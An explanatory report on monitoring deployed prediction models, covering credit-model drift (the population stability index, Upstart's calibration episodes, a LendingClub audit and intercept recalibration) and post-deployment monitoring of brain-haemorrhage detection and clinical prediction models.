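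While a lender waits for outcomes, it can check a credit model to some extent by comparing current applicants with those in the development data, as Du Pisanie and colleagues describe. This comparison can reveal a change in the mix of applicants, but not whether the same kind of applicant has become riskier, as may happen when inflation or unemployment rises.

### The population stability index

The usual measure is the population stability index (PSI). The lender divides applicants into bands, by credit score or by one input such as income, and compares the share in each band now with the share in the development data:

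PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the actual share of current applicants in band i, and eᵢ is the share expected from the development data. No term can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. By convention, a PSI below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 a moderate change, and 0.25 or more a substantial change that calls for action.

In the following example, each band held 20% of applicants when the lender built its model, and the riskier bands now hold a larger share.

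| Score band | Share at development | Share now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest risk) | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |
| 2 | 20% | 15% | 0.014 |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| 5 (highest risk) | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |

The PSI is 0.135, a moderate change, and half of it comes from the band that shrank to 10%. The index doesn't show whether applicants moved toward riskier or safer bands. If the default rates in the five bands are 2%, 4%, 6%, 10% and 18%, this shift raises the average default rate from 8% to 9.9%. If applicants had moved the other way, to 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%, the PSI would still be 0.135, but the average default rate would have fallen to 6.1%. If the default rate in every band had doubled with no change in the mix, the PSI would be zero.

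Lenders need to check individual inputs as well as the final score, because changes in two inputs can cancel out and leave the average predicted default rate steady even though the population has changed. However, checking inputs also reveals changes unrelated to risk. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a model that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a warning sign. If a new lender checks everyone's credit record for a marketing campaign, every customer gains an enquiry, and the model rates many of them as riskier although their finances are the same.

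PSI also fails when a band is empty in one of the two samples, because the logarithm becomes infinite. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) recommends the Jensen–Shannon divergence when some categories are small. This divergence stays finite because it compares each sample with the average of the two.

### Why fixed limits mislead

Two random samples from the same population almost never have identical shares in every band, so PSI is above zero even when nothing has changed. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, use an earlier result for its size. With B bands and samples of n and m applicants, PSI under no change approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, multiplied by (1/n + 1/m). Its average is therefore

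average PSI by chance ≈ (B − 1) × (1/n + 1/m)

With ten bands, this is 9 × 0.01 = 0.09 for two samples of 200 and 9 × 0.0001 = 0.0009 for two samples of 20,000. The same distribution gives the value that PSI exceeds by chance only 5% of the time.

| Applicants in each sample | Average PSI by chance | Exceeded by chance 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.09 | 0.169 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.034 |
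| 20,000 | 0.0009 | 0.0017 |

A small lender that compares samples of 200 would find a PSI above 0.10 about 35% of the time even if nothing had changed. For a large lender with samples of 20,000, a PSI of 0.05 is about 30 times the chance limit, but it counts as little change under the customary rule.

Karasan and Hekimoğlu simulated a real change by drawing two samples from normal distributions whose averages were a quarter of a standard deviation apart. A limit based on the chi-squared distribution detected the change 32% of the time with samples of 200 and 96% of the time with samples of 1,000. A change of this size corresponds to a PSI of about 0.06 in the full populations, so a lender with very large samples would almost never detect it under the 0.10 rule.

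Ba replaces the fixed limits with a test that allows for the number of bands and the size of both samples. The lender concludes that the population has changed if

PSI × nm / (n + m) > the chi-squared limit for B − 1 degrees of freedom

For the five bands above, the limit at the 5% level is 9.49. With 100 applicants in each sample, the left side is 0.135 × 50 = 6.8, so chance could explain the difference. With 200 in each, it is 13.5, so chance is unlikely to explain it. A common shortcut is to treat the development shares as exact. Ba calculates that with five bands and equal samples, this raises the false-alarm rate from the intended 5% to about 31%.

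Testing more inputs produces more false alarms. If a lender checks 20 unrelated inputs at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Ba recommends the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. Repeating the tests every month produces still more false alarms, which sequential tests are designed to limit.

A change can also be real but too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a development sample of 100,000 customers, half of them men, and a later sample of the same size with 50.5% men. Their test gives a p-value of 0.15%. Allowing for sampling error in both samples raises it to about 2.5%, which is still statistically significant, but hardly any lender would rebuild a model over half a percentage point. They suggest measures that don't depend on sample size. One is the overlap, calculated by taking the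 smaller of the two samples' shares in each band and adding these up. For the five bands above it is 85%, a figure a manager can understand without knowing statistics.

None of these measures estimates the extra losses. A lender can get a rough figure by applying past default rates to the new mix, as in the calculation where the average rose from 8% to 9.9%. That estimate assumes each band is as risky as before, but a change in the economy can change the risk in every band at once.

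### Upstart's account of its 2022 losses

Upstart is a US company whose models assess and price loans for more than 100 banks and credit unions. Most of its loans are unsecured personal loans, and according to Upstart (2025), 91% go through without human involvement by the company. Its managers judge the main credit model by its calibration and its discrimination (how well it ranks borrowers by risk), which they call separation. A lender needs both, because interest rates depend on the predicted probability as well as the ranking.

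In 2022 some of Upstart's loans were doing worse than investors had expected. Dave Girouard, then its chief executive, gave the company's explanation in *Update on Upstart's Credit Performance and Funding Model* (Girouard, 2022), where he compared default rates by vintage (all loans issued in the same quarter). Banks and credit unions, which kept lower-risk loans, could expect every vintage from 2018 to 2021 to meet its target return. Institutional investors, who bought the riskier loans, could expect 12 vintages to beat their targets and five to fall short.

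Girouard argued that Upstart's model had continued to separate safer borrowers from riskier ones. Across almost two million loans, default rates rose steadily from Upstart's safest grade to its riskiest, even among borrowers with similar credit scores. But the economy had changed default rates for most kinds of loan. Government stimulus lowered them in 2020, and they rose when it ended in late 2021. A model fitted to repayments from the stimulus period would have set interest rates too low for the period that followed.

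This explanation is plausible because a change that affects all borrowers alike can ruin a model's calibration without changing how it ranks them. The number of loans makes the evidence for it look stronger than it is. The table of default rates combines four years of vintages, so good ranking in the earlier years could hide a decline in the latest. It also covers only approved borrowers, so it doesn't show how well the model ranks all applicants. Some lenders had meanwhile paused or reduced their funding, which Girouard attributed to fear of losses in an uncertain market.

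A lender can compare vintages fairly only at the same loan age. Suppose 5% of the loans in one vintage have defaulted after 12 months, and 1.5% of the loans in a newer vintage have defaulted after three. The newer vintage may still be worse, so the lender should compare both at three months. If only 1% of the older loans had defaulted by then, the newer vintage's default rate is 50% higher.

Upstart (2023) launched an index to separate the effect of the economy from that of the borrowers. The Upstart Macro Index estimates the factor by which the economy multiplies the baseline default rate, so a value of 1.25 means 25% more defaults. Upstart regularly recalibrates its model to its latest reading of economic conditions. A high index does not necessarily mean that loans will disappoint investors, because the price may already allow for it. On Upstart's podcast *Leaders in Lending*, co-founder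 Paul Gu gives the example of loans priced for a value of 2.0 when the actual value turns out to be 1.8. Defaults are then 10% lower than expected, though still high by historical standards.

Recent readings are also uncertain. In May 2026, Upstart (2026) revised the index for March from 1.42 to 1.37. In the next monthly release, it raised March to 1.38 and cut April from 1.46 to 1.43. Revisions of this size are a problem for a lender that sets prices from the first estimate.

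### The third quarter of 2025

In the summer of 2025 the index rose almost 0.2 and then fell back. Upstart's model responded by approving fewer people, charging higher rates and offering smaller loans. The conversion rate (loans divided by genuine requests for an offer) fell from 23.9% in the second quarter to 20.6% in the third. Applications rose more than 30% over the same period, to over two million. In Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), Girouard said the model had moved quickly and was "maybe overreacting".

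Girouard called the model's temporary caution "a feature, not a bug" and argued that overreacting is better than underreacting. Gu, then chief technology officer, said that separation was the best it had ever been and that credit performance was strong. He explained that the company had designed the model to respond quickly to new repayment patterns, including those in particular groups such as federal employees or service workers, and that this could make it overreact. Sampling error also contributed, because even Upstart's data cover only a small sample of US borrowers. Gu said the company had since cut the measurement error by about half.

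American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) reports that Upstart's shares fell 14.8% and that its loan volume was $2.9 billion, below the $3.3 billion analysts had expected. John Hecht of Jefferies found the company's explanation confusing and at odds with the wider market. David Scharf of Citizens wrote that such misreadings raised questions about how much Upstart's model differed from those of other lenders that use machine learning.

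The conversion rate is a poor measure of whether the model was right because it also depends on who applies and whether they accept the offer. Gu acknowledged that the company had ended up marketing to people who were somewhat less likely to get a loan. Upstart had also begun to count requests for home loans in the denominator, though it estimates that doing so earlier would have lowered the rate by less than half a point. These factors probably don't account for the whole fall. Upstart made 428,056 loans that quarter. With similar applicants and the previous rate, it would have made roughly 60,000 to 70,000 more, depending on the adjustment for home loans.

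Nobody will learn how those missing loans would have performed. When an analyst asked whether the model had made a mistake, Girouard replied that the company didn't know. Gu said later in the call that with hindsight one could call it "a bit of a false negative", meaning that the model had turned away people who were acceptable risks. The best evidence for this is that the index soon fell back, but the index is based on people who did get loans. The faster growth of other lenders isn't conclusive either, because their additional loans could still default.

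Upstart's results improved in 2026. MarketBeat's *Upstart Q2 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026) reports second-quarter loans of $4.2 billion, up 50% from a year earlier, and an unchanged full-year forecast despite a higher risk index. For the third quarter, Upstart (2026) reported $4.1 billion in loans, up 44% from a year earlier, and a profit of $36.6 million. But Gu, by then chief executive, said the economy was "putting pressure on our near-term outlook". Upstart (2026) put the risk index at 1.53 in November, below its 2024 peak of 1.68, and at 1.49 by December 3.

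These figures show that the episode did no lasting damage to the business. They are weak evidence about the model, because a lender can grow and earn fees for several quarters before badly priced loans default. Better evidence would be the 12-month default rates of loans made in 2025, compared with the rates the model predicted when Upstart made them.

### An audit of LendingClub's loans

Outside researchers can make such a comparison with old loans from LendingClub, another US online lender, because the data are public. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of model on 134,804 loans from 2013 and tested them on 293,057 loans from 2016. They fixed their tests and thresholds before interpreting the results, so they couldn't adjust them to suit a conclusion. The default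 rate was 15.6% for the 2013 loans and 23.3% for the 2016 loans.

| Model | AUROC on held-out 2013 loans | AUROC on 2016 loans |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.652 | 0.659 |
| Logistic regression | 0.637 | 0.653 |
| Random forest | 0.612 | 0.622 |

Ranking performance was modest to begin with and did not get worse, but the predicted probabilities did, so a lender that tracked only AUROC would have missed the decline. On the 2016 loans, the expected calibration error was between 0.071 and 0.081, meaning the predictions were off by 7 to 8 percentage points on average.

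Shoeibi and colleagues also trained new models on loans from 2016 and compared them with the old ones on the same 58,612 test loans. The new models' AUROC was only 0.008 to 0.016 higher. Retraining would therefore have improved the ranking only slightly, which suggests that the old models' main problem was the overall level of their predictions.

### Correcting the intercept

Intercept recalibration raises or lowers all predictions together. It works on log-odds because adding a constant to probabilities could push some of them below 0% or above 100%. For each borrower, the analyst converts the predicted probability p to log-odds, adds a constant c, and converts the result back:

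ln[p_new / (1 − p_new)] = ln[p / (1 − p)] + c

The analyst uses the same constant, c, for everyone and chooses it so that the average corrected prediction equals the observed default rate. A computer usually finds c by trying values until the two match. In a logistic regression, adding c is the same as changing the intercept, the constant term in the model's formula.

For example, suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for half of the borrowers and 30% for the other half, an average of 20%, but 28% of all borrowers default. The odds for the two groups are 0.111 and 0.429. Adding a constant of 0.476 to the log-odds multiplies both odds by 1.61, giving 0.179 and 0.690. These correspond to probabilities of 15.2% and 40.8%, which average 28%. The correction keeps the borrowers in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change, but lending decisions can. A borrower with a predicted risk of 15% would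 have a corrected risk of 22%. A lender that loses money on borrowers above 20% would approve this borrower before the correction and refuse them afterwards.

On the 2016 loans, this adjustment cut the calibration error to between 0.005 and 0.029, a reduction of 64% to 93%. It can't correct predictions that are too extreme or too cautious, because that requires changing the slope as well. The random forest's predictions were too extreme, with a calibration slope of about 0.64 on the 2016 loans. Its slope was already 0.58 on the held-out loans from 2013, so this was a flaw in the model rather than a result of drift.

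The correction's success doesn't show why defaults rose. Multiplying everyone's odds by the same factor is exactly right under prevalence shift, but it is also exactly right if the economy raises the odds of default by the same factor for every kind of borrower, which is a simple form of concept shift. The inputs can help distinguish the two. Under prevalence shift, more applicants should have the characteristics typical of defaulters, and PSI may rise, whereas the mix of applicants may look the same as before if the economy has raised everyone's risk.

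A third possibility is that the apparent rise in defaults comes partly from how LendingClub's data were compiled. The public data set includes only loans that had reached a final status by some undocumented date, which can make the default rate too high or too low. For example, one year into a group of 100 three-year loans, 8 borrowers might have defaulted and 12 repaid early, with 80 still paying. Dropping the 80 gives a default rate of 40%, but if 8 more borrowers default later, the true rate is 16%. If instead 3 had defaulted and 27 had repaid early, the rate among finished loans would be 10%, which is too low if 16 of the 100 eventually default.

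Shoeibi and colleagues couldn't measure this effect because their data lack each loan's length and end date, but another study suggests it may be large. *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) also kept only finished LendingClub loans, and found default rates of 23.1% for 2017 and 15.8% for 2018. The number of finished loans fell from 169,300 to 56,311, probably because many of the 2018 loans were still running. Tiwari recalibrated a model without using 2018 outcomes, as a lender would have to, and the model's calibration error on the 2018 loans was still 0.059.

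The audit had to use the 2016 outcomes to find its constant, so its result is the best case for this method. A lender in 2016 would have had complete one-year labels only for loans from 2015 or earlier. It could have used those labels to correct the intercept, but the correction would have been wrong to the extent that risk had changed since.

Shoeibi and colleagues also tested whether their audit could detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. They altered the labels of some 2016 loans according to borrowers' debts and credit scores. Changing 1.5% or 4.6% of the labels didn't produce a clear signal. Changing 9.2% produced one, but only for the random forest. The audit therefore can't rule out a smaller change in which some borrowers became riskier relative to others. It also covers only one lender's approved loans and didn't compare groups of borrowers.

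### Reacting fast without reacting to noise

A lender can act sooner if it replaces the 12-month label with an earlier signal. The share of borrowers who miss their first payment is known within weeks, and the share who are 30 days late is known after three months. Suppose 3% of borrowers in past vintages missed the first payment and 9% defaulted within 12 months. If 4% of a new vintage miss the first payment, the lender can forecast a default rate of 12%. This assumes that there are still three defaults for every missed first payment, so the lender has to check that ratio whenever a vintage reaches 12 months.

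Other early signals are harder to interpret. In 2025 Upstart found that borrowers were repaying their loans faster. Its managers thought this probably reflected better household finances, which should mean fewer defaults later. But in the short run, faster repayment meant less interest to cover the losses on other loans, so the model raised its rates.

Early signals are also noisy in small groups. If 2% of borrowers normally miss the first payment, a lender expects 40 such cases among 2,000 loans, but chance alone can easily produce anywhere from 28 to 52. A 10% rise in the underlying risk adds only four cases and would go unnoticed. Among 50,000 loans, the lender expects 1,000 cases and chance typically produces about 940 to 1,060, so the 100 cases added by a 10% rise would stand out. A model that adjusts separately for many small groups, as Upstart's does, can catch a problem confined to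 one of them, but each group's figures are noisier.

One way to limit the noise is to move only part of the way towards each new reading:

new estimate = old estimate + w × (latest reading − old estimate), with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ is the typical size of real changes between readings, and σ is the typical measurement error. The formula assumes that both are roughly normally distributed and that the old estimate was accurate. Suppose the old estimate of a risk index was 1.4 and the latest reading is 1.6. If real changes and errors are typically the same size, w is 0.5 and the lender should price for 1.5. If the lender halves the measurement error, w rises to 0.8 and the estimate to 1.56. A lender that measures more precisely can therefore react more strongly to each reading, because more of the change is likely to be real.

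How strongly to react also depends on the harm each mistake does, which gives Girouard's preference for overreaction some basis. A lender can reverse an unnecessary tightening within weeks, but a fixed-rate loan priced too low stays on the books until the borrower repays or defaults. However, while investors lose money when a model reacts too little, creditworthy applicants lose access to loans when it reacts too much, and default statistics don't record that harm.

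A lender can reduce both risks by matching its response to the strength of the evidence. A rise in first missed payments might justify slightly higher rates or smaller loans for new borrowers. If the same vintage also has more borrowers 30 days late at three months than earlier vintages had at that age, the lender has grounds to correct the model's intercept. Retraining should usually wait for complete labels, unless the model has also become worse at ranking borrowers by their risk of early missed payments. The lender should keep approving a small random sample of the applicants it would now reject, since only their repayments can show whether it has tightened too far.

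## Brain-haemorrhage detection: monitoring without confirmed diagnoses

A hospital that uses software to detect brain bleeds may never learn which of the software's results were right, whereas lenders eventually learn which borrowers repaid. The software examines each head CT scan as it arrives and flags those with a suspected intracranial haemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull) so that a radiologist can read them sooner. Vendors disclose little about their models or training data, and the hospital may receive only a yes or no for each scan and a pointer to the suspicious images.

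A radiologist reads every scan, whether or not the software flags it, and writes a free-text report that usually doesn't mention the software. In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025) note that radiologists often resist requests to check the software's results as they work, and that rereading old scans takes too much expert time. Hospitals therefore have to monitor the software indirectly, by extracting the diagnosis from the report, comparing the software with other models, or watching for changes in the images.

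### Diagnoses extracted from reports

Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model for Intracranial Hemorrhage*, examined a year of head scans that one commercial product had processed. They used the language model GPT-4o to identify which radiologists' reports described a bleed. After excluding uncertain cases and bleeds that followed surgery, they had 48,208 scans, 3,136 of them with a bleed. The product had a sensitivity of 81.5% and a specificity of 97.4%, so it missed about 580 bleeds and raised about 1,170 false flags, for a PPV of 69%. Its sensitivity depended heavily on the kind of bleed.

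| Kind of bleed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Larger than 10 mm | 95.9% |
| Small | 75.2% |
| In several compartments of the skull | 93.6% |
| In one compartment | 77.8% |
| Acute | 86.8% |
| Subacute | 69.2% |
| Chronic | 66.8% |

The product had lower sensitivity but higher specificity in use than in the tests for its clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where sensitivity was 93.6% and specificity 92.3%. Chavoshi and colleagues' conclusion that it did worse in use is therefore true only of sensitivity. A stricter threshold would produce this pattern, and a different mix of bleeds might too. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Alexopoulos, Tan and colleagues, 2026) pooled 15 studies of commercial products and found an average sensitivity of 90.7% and specificity of 95.8%. The review excluded studies of chronic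 and post-operative bleeds, and the product in the table did worst on chronic ones.

Errors in the extracted labels can also make a product look worse than it is. A perfect product's measured sensitivity equals the share of labelled bleeds that are real. That share is the labels' PPV, which falls when bleeds are rare, just as the sepsis alarm's PPV falls when sepsis is rare.

Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated this effect. When 10% of scans show a bleed and the labels catch every one, a label specificity of 90% lowers the perfect product's measured sensitivity to 53%. (The paper's abstract attaches that figure to a specificity of 95%, which would give 69%.)

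This effect may be large enough to explain the product's poor result. In a check on 100 reports, GPT-4o had a specificity of 97%. Its specificity on the full set must have been higher, because at 97% more than 40% of the 3,136 labelled bleeds would have been false, and the product could hardly have flagged 81.5% of the labelled bleeds. A specificity of 99% fits the data. About 450 of the labelled bleeds would then be false, and if GPT-4o's errors were unrelated to the product's, the product's true sensitivity would be about 95%, slightly above the FDA figure. That check was too small to distinguish 99% from 100%, so the size of the shortfall remains uncertain.

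Two other studies tested how well language models extract the diagnosis. Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues (2025), in *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT*, collected 332,809 head scans from 37 US radiology practices that used a product from the company Aidoc. The product had flagged 13,569 of them. GPT-4 Turbo extracted diagnoses from the reports, and radiologists reviewed 200 randomly chosen cases. The language model was right every time it reported a bleed and in 98.8% of the cases where it reported none. According to Flanders and colleagues, all 200 cases came from the flagged scans. Such a sample can be used to estimate how many flags were false, but not how many bleeds the product missed among the roughly 319,000 scans it did not flag.

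Scanner make and image distortions (artefacts) were likely sources of false flags in the review. The odds that a flag was false were about seven times as high for scans from Philips machines and almost four times as high for scans with artefacts. The size of these effects is uncertain because there were only 200 cases. A practice that buys a new make of scanner still has good reason to check the first few hundred flags from it.

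Flanders and colleagues, from Thomas Jefferson University and other centres, used nine language models instead of one. Eight were open models that a hospital can run on its own computers, and the ninth was GPT-4o. Each model read the concluding section of 29,766 reports from 14 hospitals that used a Viz.ai product. Two radiologists then reviewed 1,726 of the reports, including every case where the language models' combined result differed from the product's. They found 236 of these reports, or 14%, too vague or incomplete to classify.

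On the remaining 1,490 reports, the best language models had an AUROC of only 0.78, compared with 0.996 in the study by Rohren and colleagues. Most of the gap is probably due to the choice of cases, since Flanders and colleagues reviewed mainly disagreements. Their instructions to the models also caused some errors, because they asked about "intracranial" bleeding without explaining the term, and the models often counted swelling or blood on the scalp.

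The choice of language model also changed how good the haemorrhage product appeared. The correlation between its calls and the labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.52 with labels from GPT-4o and 0.57 with the majority vote of all nine models. Flanders and colleagues count the higher figure in favour of combining models, but closer agreement with the product doesn't show that the labels are more accurate, since both could be wrong on the same scans. Excluding vague reports may also make the product look better than it is, because radiologists are more likely to write vaguely about difficult scans.

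### Five models that check each call

Reports arrive too late to help the radiologist who is deciding whether to trust a flag. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes the Ensembled Monitoring Model, a Stanford system designed to warn the radiologist while they are reading the scan. It consists of five neural networks of different designs, trained separately on 18,370 public head scans. It needs only the scan and the detection product's yes-or-no result.

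Each of the five submodels classifies the scan as showing a bleed or not, and the system counts how many agree with the product. If the product reports a bleed, the radiologist should have more confidence than usual when all five agree, about the same when three or four agree, and less when two or fewer do. If the product reports no bleed, confidence should fall only when all five submodels detect one. The radiologist then sets the product's answer aside and reads the scan conventionally.

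Fang and colleagues tested the system on 2,919 scans, 1,315 of which showed a bleed, using a commercial product that the FDA had cleared.

| Product's call and submodels' verdict | Product right | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bleed, all five agree | 632 | 21 |
| Bleed, at least one disagrees | 151 | 39 |
| No bleed, all five agree | 847 | 117 |
| No bleed, at least one disagrees | 697 | 415 |

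These counts imply that the product detected 783 of the 1,315 bleeds, a sensitivity of only 60%, and that its specificity was 96%. Full agreement did indicate a more reliable call. When the product reported no bleed, it was wrong in 12% of cases with full agreement and 37% of cases without it.

The value of the warnings depends on how common bleeds are. Fang and colleagues resampled their data to simulate settings where 30%, 15% or 5% of scans show a bleed. They assumed radiologists would correct every wrong prediction among the low-confidence cases and compared the relative gain in accuracy with the rate of needless reviews.

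| | 30% of scans | 15% of scans | 5% of scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product reports a bleed: gain in accuracy | 4.7% | 11% | 38% |
| Product reports a bleed: needless reviews | 0.89% | 0.45% | 0.14% |
| Product reports no bleed: gain in accuracy | 3.4% | 1.4% | 0.41% |
| Product reports no bleed: needless reviews | 1.1% | 1.3% | 1.4% |

When only 5% of scans show a bleed, about 46% of the product's positive calls are correct. A relative gain of 38% raises that to about 63%, so the warnings are clearly useful for positive calls. For negative calls, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) concludes that false alarms often outweigh the gains when bleeds are rare. Bleeds were rare in Stanford's emergency department, where only 6.5% of scans showed one, compared with 35% of inpatient scans.

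Their conclusion assumes that a needless review is as bad as a wrong call. At 5% prevalence, the warnings on negative calls would correct about 4 misses and prompt about 14 needless reviews per 1,000 calls. A hospital that considers a missed bleed more than four times as bad as a needless review should want these warnings. But the calculation exaggerates their benefit, because radiologists read the unflagged scans anyway and would find many of the bleeds without a warning. The study measured the accuracy of the product's calls after correction, not whether radiologists' reports or patients' outcomes improved.

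The main weakness is that the submodels often make the same mistakes as the product. All five also missed 117 of the 532 bleeds that the product missed, or 22%. If their errors were independent, this would almost never happen. Even if each submodel missed half of all bleeds, all five would miss the same one only 3% of the time (0.5⁵). In those 117 cases, radiologists would have been advised to be more confident in a wrong answer. Most of the shared errors involved very faint bleeds, or tumours and calcium deposits that look like blood. Because the vendor doesn't disclose its training data, nobody outside the company can tell whether the product was trained on the same public scans as the submodels.

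Error detection improved with more submodels and more training scans, up to about five submodels and 10,000 scans. The system also needs labelled scans for each new task, and Fang and colleagues found that its performance varied by gender, age and race. They suggest that hospitals could track how often the submodels agree with the product, since a change might reveal a new scanner or patient population, but they have not yet tested this use.

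### Drift in the images

A hospital can also test for changes in the images without checking whether individual predictions are correct. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tried this approach on 239,235 chest X-rays taken in an Ontario hospital system from 2016 to 2020. They used a model that looks for 14 findings, such as pneumonia. One drift detector compressed each X-ray into 512 numbers, another used the model's 14 outputs, and a third used both. Each then tested whether recent and earlier X-rays could plausibly come from the same population.

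The combined detector detected the arrival of COVID-19 in 2020, after a delay, while the model's average AUROC hardly changed. Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect drift. The result also shows that a large change in the images need not reduce average AUROC, so a drift alarm alone is a weak reason to switch off a model.

However, the average can hide harmful changes in performance on individual findings. When the researchers increased the share of X-rays from one hospital, the overall measures changed by less than 3%, but performance on some findings changed more. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the AUROC didn't measure whether the model handled the new disease safely. The labels came from software that extracted them from the radiologists' reports, and its accuracy may also have changed during the pandemic.

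The detectors were much more sensitive to some changes than to others. With 4,000 X-rays in each sample, the combined detector detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference. Detection was harder with smaller samples. When the researchers added male patients, samples of 500 X-rays never gave a clear signal, and samples of 4,000 did so only once the increase reached 40%. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

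Later work has mostly tested more obvious changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* describes a method that distinguished standard CT slices from slices in other planes, adult chest X-rays from children's, and one public collection of X-rays from another. The method could detect when a scanner sends the wrong kind of image. These experiments do not show whether it would detect a gradual rise in small bleeds, which matters more for a haemorrhage product. For known risks, simple records may work better than a general detector. For example, a hospital can count how many scans come from each make of scanner without analysing any images.

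### Radiologists who have already seen the flag

Another weakness of labels from reports is that the product can influence them, as the sepsis alarm can influence its own labels. In the study by Flanders and colleagues, as in normal practice, radiologists could see the product's result when they wrote their reports.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show a bleed and the product flags 40 of them. A radiologist working without the product would find 9 of the other 10. If the radiologist reads unflagged scans less carefully and finds only 7, the reports contain 47 bleeds. The product's measured sensitivity is then 40/47, or 85%, although its true sensitivity is 80%, and this overestimate grows as radiologists rely more on the product.

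Radiologists can also wrongly reject a flag. Rohren and colleagues found that radiologists using the Aidoc product had a sensitivity of 93.6% in the reviewed cases. If the product had flagged all of these cases, the radiologists left about 6% of the bleeds out of their reports despite a correct flag, and monitoring based on those reports would count these flags as false. Reports may therefore make the product look better or worse than it is, and a more accurate language model would not remove either error.

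### Treatment that prevents the predicted event

A radiologist's flag does not change whether a scan shows a bleed. When a model predicts a future event, however, doctors who act on its warning may prevent that event. If 40 of 100 high-risk patients would die without extra care, and warnings lead to care that saves 20 of them, the PPV falls from 40% to 20% and the model looks less accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) notes that worse discrimination after deployment may indicate a benefit.

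Retraining on these records can remove the benefit. The new model predicts a 20% risk of death for such patients, although their risk is that low only when they receive extra care. If the hospital's alert threshold is 30%, the alerts stop, the patients no longer get the extra care, and their death rate returns to 40%.

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated such effects with records of about 130,000 intensive-care admissions at hospitals in New York and Boston. For a model that predicts death, they divided the records into ten periods, trained the model on one period and applied it to the next. In that next period, they changed the recorded outcome from death to survival for a set share of the patients whose deaths the model had correctly predicted. They then retrained the model on the altered records and repeated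 the process. Before each evaluation, they set the model's threshold to catch 90% of deaths.

When treatment prevented only 5% of correctly predicted deaths, one round of retraining lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74 and the specificity from 0.44 to 0.27. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk. Averaged over all rounds, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48, and to 0.41 when treatment prevented half of the predicted deaths. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that in the final journal version, specificity fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining. These are relative losses, so the drop from 0.44 to 0.27 is 39%.

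Much of the damage at low rates of prevention may come from the simulation's assumption that some patients die because doctors neglect them after the model predicts they will survive. To represent this, the simulation changed 1% of correctly predicted survivors into deaths. If 100 of 1,000 patients die and the model has the sensitivity and specificity above, preventing 5% of the predicted deaths changes 4 or 5 labels, and neglect changes another 4. Because the added deaths occur among patients who looked healthy, the retrained model needs a lower threshold to keep catching 90% of deaths, and the lower threshold creates many more false alarms. The results therefore depend partly on how often such neglect happens, and hospitals have little data on that.

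A model can also spoil the training data for other models. Vaid and colleagues simulated a hospital that first used a model to prevent kidney injury and then trained another model to predict death. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 followed a kidney injury. When using the first model prevented half of the injuries it correctly predicted, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the records. The new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54, but its AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83. In a third simulation, two models ran at the same time, and acting on one model's prediction changed the patient's condition enough to make the other model's prediction out of date. ACP Internist reports that each model reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

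This kind of feedback already occurs outside simulations. Family doctors in Scotland can see a score for each patient's risk of emergency admission. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that doctors may respond to the score, which would be a problem for developing the next version.

Retraining can still help hospitals. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, the AUROC of an unchanged model fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024. The AUROC of a model retrained every week fell only from 0.851 to 0.838, and the model became better calibrated. Monthly retraining worked almost as well. The study simulated retraining on past records, so the model's predictions could not influence who was admitted.

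Theory also suggests the kind of feedback matters. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, repeated retraining recovers the factors that a model does not influence, even when the model's influence is strong. The proof concerns positive feedback, where a prediction makes itself more likely to come true, whereas preventing a predicted death is negative feedback.

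Vaid and colleagues tested two remedies. One adds an input that records whether doctors acted on a prediction, and the other excludes patients from the training data if doctors did so. Both helped, but neither fully restored specificity, and neither made a noticeable difference to the later model for predicting death when doctors prevented many kidney injuries. Excluding patients also leaves fewer examples of the high-risk cases that the model most needs to recognise. Both remedies require a record of who received an alert and what the staff did next. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* urges health systems to start keeping such records promptly.

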